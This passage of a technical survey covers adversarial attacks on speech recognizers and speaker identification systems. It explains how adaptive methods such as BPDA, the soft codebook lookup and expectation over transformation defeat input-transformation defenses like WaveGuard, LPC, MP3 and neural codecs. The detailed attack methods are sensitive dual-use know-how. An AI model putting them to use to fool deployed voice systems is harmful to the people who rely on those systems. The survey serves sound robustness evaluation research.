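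*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested WaveGuard on Whisper-small alongside its low-pass filter, measuring the word error rate of the defended transcripts rather than how well WaveGuard detected attacks. WaveGuard raised the error rate on clean LibriSpeech by about two points, to 6.8 percent. The error rate was 15.5 percent under PGD, nearly the same as with the filter, and 55.4 percent under VMI-FGSM, 13 points higher than with the filter. On Mandarin speech, the character error rate was 57.1 percent under VMI-FGSM and 59.5 percent under MI-FGSM.

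The same paper introduces an attack that also rebuilds speech. It alters the internal description that a speech network computes from a recording, and a vocoder turns the altered description back into audio. Without a defense, Whisper-small had a word error rate of 75.4 percent on the attacked English recordings, and WaveGuard lowered it only to 57.0 percent. On Mandarin, WaveGuard lowered the character error rate only from 72.3 to 70.3 percent. The attacker did not take WaveGuard into account when making these recordings.

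## Attacking through a transformation by approximating its gradient

In most of the tests so far, the attacker knew nothing about the transformation. An adaptive attack instead lowers the recognizer's loss on g(x + δ), the audio the recognizer receives. Each step needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the untransformed samples, so the gradient must pass backwards through g. Several of the transformations described above block it.

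### Obfuscated gradients

Let y = g(x) be the transformed audio and L the recognizer's loss. If g treats each sample separately, as rounding does, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\cdot g'(x_i).$$

Rounding to multiples of 256 turns both 1,000 and 1,001 into 1,024. Since a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, the derivative g′ is zero except at the midpoints between multiples, where the output jumps and has no derivative. The gradient is therefore zero for practically every sample, and an attack that follows it never changes the audio. A tester could mistake the attack's failure for a secure defense, even though a small perturbation may fool the recognizer.

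In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call such gradients obfuscated and describe three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the operation has no useful derivative or causes numerical errors. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense uses random numbers. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control over long chains of repeated computation. Rounding and codecs shatter the gradient. Griffin-Lim could make it vanish or explode because it repeats the same estimation step many times.

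Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference that were said to withstand white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

They also list signs that an attack has stalled for this reason:

- An attack that takes a single large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
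- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs where the gradient does not.
- A larger bound does not make the attack more successful.

A properly working attack could not produce any of these results. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does better, something is wrong with the white-box one. Several of these signs of a faulty attack appear in the results for audio defenses below.

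### Using a substitute derivative

The workaround for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In each step, the attacker runs the real transformation and the real recognizer forwards and computes the true loss. Going backwards, the attacker uses the recognizer's true gradient but replaces the derivative of g with that of a similar function that has a useful one. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest choice is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

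$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_y L(y)\big|_{y=g(x)}.$$

This version is the straight-through estimator. The attacker rounds the audio, computes the recognizer's gradient for the rounded audio, and uses that gradient to adjust the unrounded audio.

The identity has the same average slope as the staircase. As the earlier calculation showed, rounding the samples preserves the size of a small change on average. Suppose an attack moves all 48,000 samples of a three-second clip by 10 units, each in the direction given by its gradient, and every sample matters equally to the loss. With q = 256, about 4 percent of the rounded samples jump to an adjacent level and the rest don't change. If the loss responds in proportion to these jumps, its expected change is exactly the one calculated with the identity, and the random variation around it is only about 2 percent of that change.

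The loss does not change in exact proportion to jumps of 256 units, so single steps can go wrong. The attack recovers because it repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times, each time computing the gradient on the audio that the recognizer receives. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes that BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

The real transformation has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the smooth substitute in both directions, the attack either failed or became many times less effective. BPDA was much stronger than an earlier attack on thermometer encoding, an image defense that turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. The earlier attack, which the defense's developers had designed for it, left the classifier with 50 percent accuracy. BPDA, with a smooth ramp replacing the encoding in the backward pass, reduced accuracy to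 1 percent with a perturbation half as large.

Image defenses also include reducing the number of levels per pixel, which corresponds to rounding audio samples, and JPEG compression, which corresponds to MP3. The attack got past both defenses by using the identity as a substitute for the transformation when approximating the gradient.

### When the identity works and when it fails

A short calculation shows what a substitute must get right. Let v be the recognizer's gradient at the transformed audio. With the identity, the attacker changes the input by -ηv, where η is the step size. Let the matrix J describe how the output of the transformation responds, on average, to small changes in its input. The output then changes by -ηJv, and the loss changes by approximately

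$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\; v^{\top} J v.$$

The step helps the attacker if v⊤Jv is positive. For rounding, J is close to the identity matrix, so v⊤Jv is about the squared length of v, and the step works nearly as well as it would without the defense.

A filter that weakens some frequencies without shifting them in time can't make the expression negative. The attacker still moves in a useful direction, but the attack is louder than necessary because part of the perturbation is in frequencies that the filter removes.

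Shifts in time are a bigger problem. If the transformation only delays the recording by 4 samples, a quarter of a millisecond at 16,000 samples a second, a listener won't notice. But a 2,000 Hz tone has a period of 8 samples, so the delay turns its peaks into troughs, and a step that should lower the loss at 2,000 Hz raises it. The same happens, to a smaller degree, at the other frequencies between 1,000 and 3,000 Hz, a range that carries much of the information in speech. The attacker can measure a fixed delay and shift the gradient back, but needs a better substitute if the delay varies with frequency or over time.

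Transformations that rebuild speech remove the sample-by-sample correspondence between input and output. Mel inversion estimates new phases, so a peak in the input may come out as a trough or at a slightly different time. LPC returns filtered noise, and the recognizer's gradient then gives changes to individual samples of that noise. Adding the same changes to the original speech doesn't produce them in the output. BPDA therefore depends more on the output waveform lining up with the original than on the two sounding similar.

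### An attack that survives MP3

In the paper that introduced their basic attack, Carlini and Wagner also attacked through MP3 compression by approximating its gradient with the identity. They looked for a recording that DeepSpeech would transcribe as the target phrase after compression. At each step they compressed and decompressed the audio, computed the gradient of the CTC loss with respect to the result, and applied that gradient directly to the uncompressed recording. They write that individual steps are probably wrong but that the errors average out.

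The attack succeeded, but it needed a much louder perturbation than without MP3, about 15 dB higher or 5.6 times the amplitude. In Das and colleagues' tests, no targeted attack succeeded behind MP3, but only because their attacker did not account for the codec. Carlini and Wagner describe their attack only briefly and do not give the bit rate, which strongly affects a codec's strength. At a high rate, MP3 keeps most of the waveform, so the identity function approximates it well.

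### Exact gradients for smoothing, resampling and rebuilding

Some transformations need no substitute because their true gradient is informative. Average smoothing over seven samples, for example, adds a seventh of each input sample to seven output samples. In backpropagation, each input sample receives a seventh of the gradient at each of those outputs, so the attacker gets the recognizer's gradient smoothed over the same window.

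Median smoothing passes the gradient to only one sample in each window, the median. If the window holds 10, 15, 11, 300, 13, 14 and 12, the median is 13. Raising 13 to 13.5 raises the output by 0.5, while slightly changing any of the other six has no effect. As the attack changes the samples, others become the median and receive the gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore count median smoothing among the differentiable transformations, together with average smoothing, downsampling and filters with fixed settings. All of these protected their speaker identification system less well once the white-box attacks took them into account.

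For WaveGuard, Hussain and colleagues used the two-transcript loss introduced earlier. They gave both CTC terms the same weight, because the two were of similar size, and dropped the separate penalty on loudness:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell(g(x+\delta),\,t).$$

With the straight-through estimator, the gradient is the sum of two recognizer gradients, one computed on the perturbed recording and one on its transformed version. If the two gradients point in different directions, a step that helps one transcript can harm the other.

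The attack ran for 5,000 steps. Each step moved every sample by a fixed amount in the direction that lowered the loss, then clipped the perturbation to an L-infinity bound, initially 500 on the 16-bit scale. Whenever both transcripts matched the target phrase exactly, the attack saved the perturbation and reduced the bound by a fifth. It returned the quietest successful perturbation, or the last one if none succeeded.

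Attacks using the straight-through estimator defeated rounding and the shelf filters with quiet perturbations, but needed loud ones to defeat resampling. This may be because the estimator treats resampling as the identity function, which doesn't account for the frequencies that the lower sampling rate discards or folds onto others. Hussain and colleagues therefore replaced resampling, in the backward pass only, with a differentiable interpolation routine from the machine learning library TensorFlow.

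After these attacks the detector did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.31 for resampling, 0.11 for rounding and 0.45 for filtering. A value below 0.5 means the adversarial recordings tended to look less suspicious than the clean ones. The attack had made the transcripts before and after the transformation nearly identical, whereas a clean recording's transcript usually loses a few letters. With the thresholds from the earlier tests, the detector classified exactly half of the recordings correctly, as it would if it flagged nothing.

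### Breaking LPC

Approximating the gradient with the identity fails most clearly for LPC. Hussain and colleagues started with a bound of 2,000, which already allows an audible perturbation, and raised it to 16,000, about half of full scale. At 16,000, the perturbation was on average 2 dB louder than the speech, but the detector still caught every adversarial recording. At both bounds, 85 percent of the characters in the transcripts after LPC differed from the target phrase.

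The attack also did worse at the easier half of its task, getting the target phrase from the untransformed audio. Without a defense, much quieter perturbations had produced the exact phrase every time. With the useless LPC gradient added to the sum, 31 percent of the characters in that transcript were wrong at the lower bound and 34 percent at the higher. The LPC term evidently acted much like noise and disturbed the other term.

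Multiplying the bound by eight did not help, and the attack failed even when it could drown out the speaker. Both are signs of a stalled attack, so Hussain and colleagues set out to build a better one.

They reimplemented LPC so that TensorFlow could compute its derivative. LPC analysis finds the prediction weights a for each window by solving a system of linear equations. Write it as Ra = r, where R and r hold averages of products of nearby samples. If a small change to the audio changes these averages by dR and dr, the weights change by

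$$da = R^{-1}(dr - dR\,a).$$

This formula exists whenever the equations have a unique solution. The rest of the transformation filters a noise signal with these weights and adds up the overlapping windows, and both operations have derivatives. The attacker can now use the gradient to find changes to the speech that alter its resonances and, through them, the rebuilt audio.

The attack succeeded with the original LPC in the forward pass and the differentiable version in the backward pass, but only when larger perturbations were allowed. At a bound of 500, the detector's AUC was still 0.94, and no transformed recording yielded the exact target phrase. When the bound could start at 4,000, the AUC fell to 0.21, and 73 percent of the transformed recordings yielded the exact phrase. The final perturbations peaked at 2,167 on average. Using the identity function in the backward pass had left the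 detector perfect with almost the same amount of perturbation.

Hussain and colleagues also fixed the random seed, so LPC filtered the same noise signal in the attack and in the defense. This gives the attacker complete knowledge, as a white-box test should. If the defender drew new noise for each recording, the attacker would have less information, and the attack would have to work for many possible noise signals.

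The straight-through estimator also failed for Mel inversion, and Hussain and colleagues again built a differentiable version, which passes gradients back through every round of Griffin-Lim's phase estimate. Starting from a bound of 4,000, the attack lowered the AUC to 0.48, but only 31 percent of the transformed recordings produced the exact phrase. Larger bounds made the attack more successful, so it doesn't show that sign of a stalled gradient. Still, the gradient through repeated phase estimates may be less reliable than the one through LPC, and a better attack might need less perturbation.

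### Variable and constant bit rates in speaker identification

Chen and colleagues tested BPDA on a wider range of codecs, and the results varied by setting. They covered 22 transformations and seven kinds of attack, four white-box and three black-box. For the main tests they used 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings from ten speakers. Each adaptive attack searched for a recording that the system would attribute to the wrong person after the transformation. For rounding and all seven codec settings, they treated the transformation as the identity function in the backward pass.

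Using the identity function to approximate the gradient defeated rounding and also worked against MP3 and AAC at a variable bit rate. When the attacker didn't know about the codec, these two settings had preserved nearly nine in ten identifications against the Carlini and Wagner attack at the lowest confidence. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy by 70 percent with AAC and 60 percent with MP3, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell by at most about 4 dB.

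Against codecs with a constant bit rate (Opus, Speex, AMR, and the constant-rate versions of MP3 and AAC), attacks with a fixed L-infinity bound of 0.002 did no better with BPDA than without it. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which has no fixed bound, succeeded, but with much louder perturbations. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 53 to about 33 dB for constant-rate AAC and to about 35 dB for constant-rate MP3. Chen and colleagues note that this is close to the 15 dB that Carlini and Wagner needed for speech recognition.

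They compared the codecs' output with the original audio and found that rounding and the variable-rate codecs stayed much closer to the identity than the constant-rate ones did, which agrees with the condition derived above. They attribute the gap to codecs spending unequal numbers of bits on different parts of the speech, which they say puts the decoded audio out of time with the original. They suggest aligning the two before using the gradient, or finding a more accurate substitute. However, unequal bits alone wouldn't shift the audio, and although encoders do add delays, a fixed delay should affect both settings of MP3 alike. The coarser rounding at a low constant rate, which sets whole frequency bands to zero, is probably at least as important.

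The black-box attacks reversed the pattern. FAKEBOB, one of the three, submits many slightly altered copies of a recording and estimates a slope from the changes in the system's scores, so it never computes a derivative of the codec. When it took the codec into account, accuracy fell by 53 percent for constant-rate AAC and by 17 percent for constant-rate MP3. For the variable-rate versions, accuracy was higher against the adaptive attack than against the non-adaptive one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a changing bit rate makes the scores jump too irregularly for the attack to estimate the slope.

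Constant-rate AAC withstood the bounded white-box attacks but lost much of its effect against an attacker with less information. By the reasoning in *Obfuscated Gradients*, this suggests a problem with the white-box attack. The variable-rate codecs disrupted the black-box attack but did little against the white-box one. A defender who tested against only one kind of attack would have chosen the wrong setting for the other.

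The lack of a good gradient also limits the defender. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial recordings to the training data, depends on producing strong attacks quickly. Chen and colleagues left codecs out of their adversarial training experiments because BPDA did not give useful gradients.

### Neural codecs and the soft code lookup

A neural codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list, which shatters the gradient as rounding does. Prescott and colleagues attacked EnCodec, DAC and Mimi with BPDA, treating the entire codec as the identity. To smooth out the jumps between entries, they averaged the loss over eight copies of the audio, each with a little random noise added, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). They ran the attack on 500 of the 1,000 recordings from their non-adaptive test, with the same codec settings as before. The table gives word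 error rates in percent at L-infinity bounds of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

| Codec | Whisper, 0.005 | Whisper, 0.01 | Whisper, 0.02 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.01 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 59.2 | 104.7 | 107.5 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 30.1 |
| Opus | 21.9 | 32.6 | 55.1 | 21.9 | 29.9 | 47.0 |
| EnCodec | 7.1 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| DAC | 7.0 | 8.7 | 16.1 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
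| Mimi | 7.0 | 10.8 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 13.5 |

At the smallest bound, Whisper's error rate behind the neural codecs was about 7 percent, less than two points above its rate on clean, uncompressed speech. It was 22 percent behind Opus and 59 percent behind MP3, and the ordinary attack without any codec had raised it to 77 percent. Taken at face value, these results mean that the neural codecs removed almost all of the attack's effect.

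A comparison with the non-adaptive test casts doubt on this. In that test, the attacker did not know about the codec and had a bound of 0.001, and Whisper's error rate was 9 to 11 percent with the same three codecs. The BPDA attacker knew the codec and had five times the bound, but caused a lower error rate. That attacker could have used the non-adaptive attack instead, so BPDA was optimizing the perturbation poorly. Prescott and colleagues also tracked the loss during the attack and found that it barely moved, even at larger bounds.

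The ranking in the table therefore depends on how well the identity approximates each codec, as well as on the codecs themselves. MP3 is designed to reproduce the waveform, so the identity fits it better and the attack makes progress. A neural codec's decoder generates speech that sounds like the input, but its samples need not match those of the input.

Prescott and colleagues then replaced the hard choice of an entry with a weighted average of all the entries in the codebook. The attack, which they call SoftVQ-PGD, gives entry e_j the weight

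$$w_j(r) = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(-\|r-e_l\|^2/\tau)},$$

where r is the vector to be replaced. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favor the nearest entry. When τ approaches zero, the nearest entry gets all the weight, and the soft lookup becomes the real one. For larger values the result moves smoothly as r moves, with the derivative

$$\frac{\partial \tilde{Q}}{\partial r} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(e),$$

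where $\tilde Q$ is the weighted average and $\mathrm{Cov}_w(e)$ the spread of the entries around it under these weights. The gradient also passes through the codec's encoder and decoder, which are ordinary networks with exact derivatives.

In the earlier example, where the codebook entries are 0, 4, 8 and 12, the real lookup turns both 7.3 and 6.9 into 8. With τ = 10, the soft lookup turns them into 7.33 and 6.93, so its slope is close to 1 and the attacker's change shows up in the output. With τ = 1, almost all the weight falls on 8 and the slope at 7.3 is about 0.001, so the gradient practically vanishes again. A temperature that works for one codebook can therefore be useless for another whose entries lie further apart.

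With the soft lookup, the loss moved much further during the attack, and Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 made many more errors at low and medium numbers of codebooks. Medium numbers had often looked best in the non-adaptive test. Against SoftVQ-PGD, the error rate mostly stayed level or fell as Prescott and colleagues added codebooks, except for DAC with Whisper. A defender who chose the number of codebooks from the non-adaptive curve would have picked a setting whose advantage largely disappears against an attacker who knows about the codec.

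The soft attack may still be too weak. Prescott and colleagues lowered the temperature from about 1.0 to 0.1 in the same way for every codec and number of codebooks, though they warn that the same temperature can be sharp for one and soft for another. They don't present the results as the worst an attacker could do. The attack also uses the soft lookup in the forward pass and returns to the real codec only for scoring, which departs from the advice in *Obfuscated Gradients* to keep the real transformation in the forward pass. The three attacks they compared leave out an intermediate one that would use the identity for the lookup alone and exact gradients for the encoder and decoder. Including it would help separate the harm done by ignoring the lookup from that done by ignoring the networks around it.

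### Robust defense or weak gradient

When BPDA fails, either the transformation removes what the attacker needs, or the substitute gradient is too poor to find a perturbation that exists. A poor gradient explains most of the apparent strength of LPC and the neural codecs, because a better gradient on the same defense changed the result. Chen and colleagues did not try a better substitute for the constant-rate codecs in speaker identification, but the success of FAKEBOB makes a poor gradient the likely explanation for AAC and, less clearly, for MP3.

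The first explanation can still be partly true. The attack through a differentiable LPC succeeded, but it needed perturbations many times larger than those that fooled an undefended DeepSpeech, so the transformation did make this attack harder. That increase is an upper limit on how much larger the perturbations must be, because a later attack might succeed with quieter ones, and no experiment of this kind can rule that out.

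In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers protected by compression. Some of the compression models were neural networks trained to make the decoded image look realistic. Where compression has erased the texture of leaves, for instance, such a model fills in plausible leaves. The attacks used the compression models' own gradients, BPDA with the identity, or BPDA with a U-Net trained to imitate the compression. The U-Net and the models' own gradients gave the strongest attacks. Räber and colleagues measured accuracy against the best attack for each model.

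When attacked through a smooth approximation of JPEG's rounding, a standard classifier defended by JPEG was 5.2 percent accurate at the smallest perturbation bound and 0.2 percent accurate at twice that bound. With CRDR, a compression model whose realism can be adjusted, accuracy at the smallest bound was 16.3 percent for low realism and 34.5 percent for high realism. At four times that bound, accuracy fell to 4.1 and 8.0 percent. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction makes attacks harder and that masked gradients do not explain the added difficulty.

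Their comparison is more informative than most because CRDR is a single model with one setting changed, and the attack was aware of the defense at both settings. However, the advantage of realism shrinks as the perturbation bound grows. Their attacks also took only 10 steps unless stated otherwise, while *Obfuscated Gradients* used between 100 and 10,000, and more steps might reduce the advantage.

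If the finding carried over to speech, a neural codec that produces natural-sounding speech should be harder to attack than MP3 at a very low bit rate, even when the attacker has good gradients. The experiments on audio can't settle this because Prescott and colleagues varied the number of codebooks, which changes both the realism of the speech and the amount of information that gets through.

A defense can also stop an attack by being imprecise. Defense-GAN, the image defense that BPDA only partly broke in *Obfuscated Gradients*, replaces each image with the closest one that a trained generator can produce. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial images that the generator can produce, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The real search altered them, so the attack succeeded only 45 percent of the time. Mel inversion also gets part of its protection from imprecision, but the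 errors of Griffin-Lim help the recognizer only as long as attackers cannot predict them well enough to compensate.

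## Random transformations and attacks that average over them

Adaptive attacks are easiest when the transformation never changes, because the attacker can run the same one in every step. A defender can make them harder by choosing the settings at random for each recording. These settings could include a codec's bitrate, the downsampling rate, a filter's cutoff, or an offset added before rounding. The attacker may know the range of settings but not which ones the defender chose.

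A small change of setting can undo a finely tuned perturbation. Suppose the defender adds an offset u to every sample and then rounds to multiples of 256. With u = 0, raising a sample from 890 to 900 moves it past the rounding boundary at 896, so the recognizer receives 1,024 instead of 768. With u = -10, both values round to 768 and the attacker's change disappears. But every setting in the range must leave ordinary speech recognizable, which rules out many of the settings that disrupt perturbations most.

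### Averaging the loss over the settings

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed the same problem for images in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An altered image that fooled a classifier often no longer did so when photographed from another angle. They therefore optimized each image across many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT). In one test, a classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints.

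Against a recovery defense that draws its transformation g from a distribution G, the attacker solves

$$\text{minimize}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\big[\ell(g(x+\delta),t)\big]\quad\text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where ℓ is the loss for the target phrase t. The original version limits the average difference between the images after transformation, as the classifier sees them. Audio attackers usually limit the perturbation before transformation, because that is what people hear.

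Computing the expected value exactly is usually impossible, so in each step the attacker draws K transformations and averages their gradients:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\big[\ell(g(x+\delta),t)\big]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta\,\ell(g_k(x+\delta),t).$$

If the gradient from a single draw has standard deviation s, the average of K draws has standard deviation s/√K. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many draws, and each draw needs its own forward and backward pass through the recognizer. Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour for up to 5,000 steps. With 16 draws per step, it would take about 16 hours if the graphics card processed the draws one at a time.

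Attackers can save time by taking many small steps with few draws each, because some of the errors cancel across steps. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 draws per step, reusing up to 80 percent of them from the previous step. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

### An example with three bitrates

Suppose the defender picks 8, 16 or 24 kbps with equal probability, and the attacker is considering whether to make a 1 kHz or a 3 kHz tone in the perturbation louder. The invented numbers below give the change in the loss when each tone is made slightly louder. A negative change is better for the attacker.

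| Bitrate | 1 kHz tone | 3 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kbps | -1 | 0 |
| 16 kbps | -2 | +1 |
| 24 kbps | -3 | -4 |
| Average | -2 | -1 |

An attacker who prepared only for 24 kbps would rely mostly on the 3 kHz tone. The codec deletes that tone at 8 kbps, and at 16 kbps the tone hurts the attack. Averaging over the bitrates favors the 1 kHz tone, which helps at all of them.

A single draw is a poor estimate of the average. For the 3 kHz tone, draws have a standard deviation of about 2.2 around a mean of -1, so the attacker would have to average about 75 of them to reduce the noise to a quarter of the mean. But with only three bitrates, the attacker can get the exact average by running all three in each step, which takes three times the computation of running one. Sampling matters when there are too many settings to list, as with a continuous range of filter cutoffs or fresh noise on every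 sample.

Many attacks use only the sign of the gradient, and for these it also matters whether the attacker averages before or after taking the sign. Taking the sign separately for each randomly drawn bitrate would leave the 3 kHz tone unchanged at 8 kbps, make it quieter at 16 kbps and make it louder at 24 kbps, so the changes would cancel out. Averaging the gradients first and then taking the sign makes the tone louder at every step.

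If a defense picks one of the three bitrates at random, a perturbation that works at only one of them succeeds in a third of attempts, but an attacker who can play it five times has an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Retrying is riskier against a detection defense because each failure may raise an alarm.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) criticizes tests that score a random image defense on one draw or on the 10 to 30 draws that the attack used. In such a test, an input that the defense handles correctly on average can still fail by chance. The paper proposes that the defender average the classifier's outputs over many draws before deciding. This makes the decisions steadier but also gives the attacker a nearly fixed target.

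### Random gradients and missing gradients

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging gradients over the random transformations, while Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces a missing gradient with the derivative of a similar function. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* justifies the averaging by noting that the gradient of an expected value equals the expected value of the gradient. Averaging works against a filter with a random cutoff because every filter in the range has a usable gradient.

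Rounding with a random offset breaks this rule. With an offset between -128 and 128, a sample of 1,000 becomes 1,024 in about 91 percent of draws and 768 in the rest, which averages to exactly 1,000. If the attacker lowers the sample to 950, the average output also falls to 950, so the expected loss can change smoothly as the attacker changes the audio. But the gradient of each draw is zero almost everywhere, so averaging the gradients of many draws also gives zero.

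Attacking a codec with a random bitrate requires both averaging over the random choices and approximating the codec's gradient. In each step, the attacker draws several bitrates, runs the audio through the real codec at each one, passes the recognizer's gradients back through a stand-in such as the identity function, and averages the results. If the defense rounds samples with a random offset, the offset helps the attacker, because the identity function then matches the average output for every sample value.

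Averaging removes only the errors that differ from draw to draw. If the stand-in gradient points in the wrong direction at every bitrate, averaging more draws does not correct it. Prescott and colleagues encountered this problem with neural codecs. Their codecs had fixed settings, so the averaging covered only the faint noise that the attacker added. In trials on 50 recordings, varying the number of draws, the amount of noise and the number of steps did not change the overall result. The attack improved when they replaced the identity function with the soft codebook lookup.

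### Perturbations computed for many rooms

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, brought EOT to speech recognition. They wanted perturbations that would survive being played through a loudspeaker in a room the attacker had never seen. A simulator computes the echoes from the size of the room, the positions of loudspeaker and microphone, and how long sound takes to die away. The result is a room impulse response r, the sound a microphone would pick up from a single click. Convolving it with the recording adds the echoes:

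$$t(x) = x * r.$$

This operation has an exact gradient, so the attack needs no BPDA.

The attack on the Lingvo recognizer sampled one random room at each gradient step. It started with an L-infinity bound of 2,000 on the 16-bit scale and, over 2,000 steps, lowered the bound whenever the perturbation worked in a single random room. It then raised the bound by 300 or 400 and ran another 4,000 steps, counting a perturbation as successful only if it worked in all ten random rooms.

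Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms to compute the perturbations and 100 others to test them. Lingvo produced the exact target sentence 63 percent of the time with the smaller increase and 65 percent with the larger one. Perturbations computed without simulated rooms never succeeded. In the same test rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31 percent of clean recordings without error, about half the rate at which it produced the attacker's sentences.

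Listeners reported noise in all of the recordings with these perturbations, compared with 6 percent of the clean ones. Qin and colleagues then adjusted the perturbations to hide them below the masking threshold. This lowered the attack's success rate to 50 percent, and listeners still heard noise 83 percent of the time. Hussain and colleagues got a similar success rate, 47 percent, with their version of the attack.

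Qin and colleagues tested only in simulation and say that their recordings do not fully work when played in a real room. *Imperio* (2019) used a similar approach against Kaldi, and its recordings fooled the recognizer when played through the air, even in rooms whose properties the attacker did not know and without a direct path from loudspeaker to microphone.

WaveGuard's transformations detected nearly all of these recordings, so robustness to rooms carried over poorly. Optimizing for rooms did help a little, since Hussain and colleagues found that most of the transformations changed the transcript less than they did for Qin's masked attack. But a room mostly strengthens some frequencies, weakens others and adds delayed copies of the sound, whereas resampling through 6 kHz deletes everything above 3 kHz. Mel inversion estimates new phases for each window, while a room's effect on phase stays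 the same throughout the recording. The perturbation was never optimized to withstand changes like these. An attacker who knew about WaveGuard would have to include its transformations in the average, which would probably make the perturbation louder.

### Adding random noise before recognition

The simplest random transformation adds noise to the recording. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) adapted such a defense from image classification, where the program classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. At first, the noise raised DeepSpeech2's word error rate on clean LibriSpeech from 9.7 percent to 27 percent at a noise level of 0.01 and to 63 percent at 0.02.

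Voting on whole transcripts did not help, because 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts. Olivier and Raj therefore used ROVER, a program that lines up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. With 16 copies and a recognizer trained further on noisy speech, the error rates were 9 and 12 percent. This requires running the recognizer 16 times per recording.

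They evaluated the defense with adaptive attacks that averaged 16 gradients per step and treated the noise-reduction filter in some versions of the defense as the identity function. Attacks on their best model needed perturbations ten times larger (20 dB) to get even part of the target sentence transcribed. Against untargeted attacks at equal loudness, the word error rate improved by 30 to 50 percent.

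The theory behind the method does not explain this result. In theory, the noisy versions of x and x + δ are hard to tell apart if the noise level is much higher than the total length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂. For samples between -1 and 1, a noise level of 0.01 is about 328 on the 16-bit scale. A perturbation of 30 units on each of 48,000 samples has a length of about 6,600, which is 20 times the noise level. The evidence for the defense therefore comes from the attacks it was tested against, and a stronger attack could weaken it.

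### Attackers who cannot see the gradient

Chen and colleagues report that most randomized transformations withstood black-box adaptive attacks on speaker identification. Their adaptive tests covered two such transformations. One adds random noise to the recording, and the other, feature compression, groups similar rows of the feature table and replaces each group with its average. The groups can differ from run to run because the clustering starts from randomly chosen rows.

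Both transformations resisted FAKEBOB and SirenAttack, two black-box attacks that use the system's scores to search for a perturbation. Kenansville, which uses only the system's decisions, succeeded because it distorts the recording heavily enough to overcome the added noise. White-box attacks with EOT also succeeded against both transformations, though some needed a higher confidence setting and hence more distortion. Adversarial recordings therefore exist, and FAKEBOB and SirenAttack failed at least partly because they could not find them.

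The number of queries probably explains much of that failure. FAKEBOB estimates a slope from small differences in the scores, which random changes can hide. The attack used 50 altered copies in each of up to 200 rounds, or up to 10,000 queries. Averaging repeated queries to reduce the random variation tenfold would take 100 times as many queries. At one query a second, the attack would then take more than eleven days instead of under three hours.

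Experiments on images support both sides of this argument. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that averaging 5 or 10 answers per input weakened random defenses even when the total number of queries stayed the same, although the defense it proposed remained the most robust. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) argues that averaging uses up the queries such attacks try to save, and that the estimated gradients remain wrong because the models are highly nonlinear. Randomness may therefore protect a service that limits queries, but this protection ends if the attacker obtains the model's weights.

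An attacker who knows the model's weights must still average gradients over enough random draws. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues combined both transformations with adversarial training and attacked with PGD. Accuracy stopped falling at about 50 draws per step for added noise and 275 for feature compression. At 100 steps, 275 draws require 27,500 gradient computations per recording, compared with 100 for the model without a transformation. Under the strongest PGD settings, accuracy was 60.6 percent with feature compression and 47.0 percent without it, so compression still helped despite the averaging. An attack with higher confidence succeeded nearly every time, but with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 15.6 dB.

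*DRIFT* (2025) likewise found that an image defense looked better when the attack used too few draws. Increasing the draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 6 points at the smallest perturbation bound and by about 19 at larger ones. The 16 draws in Olivier and Raj's test may therefore have been too few, although the number needed depends on the model and the transformation.

### Diffusion models and recent tests

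Defenses that rebuild the input with a diffusion model are also random, since they add noise before removing it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examined image defenses of this type and found that perturbations computed with different random draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Gradients from EOT were only slightly more correlated. Averaging over draws helps an attacker little if each draw requires a different perturbation.

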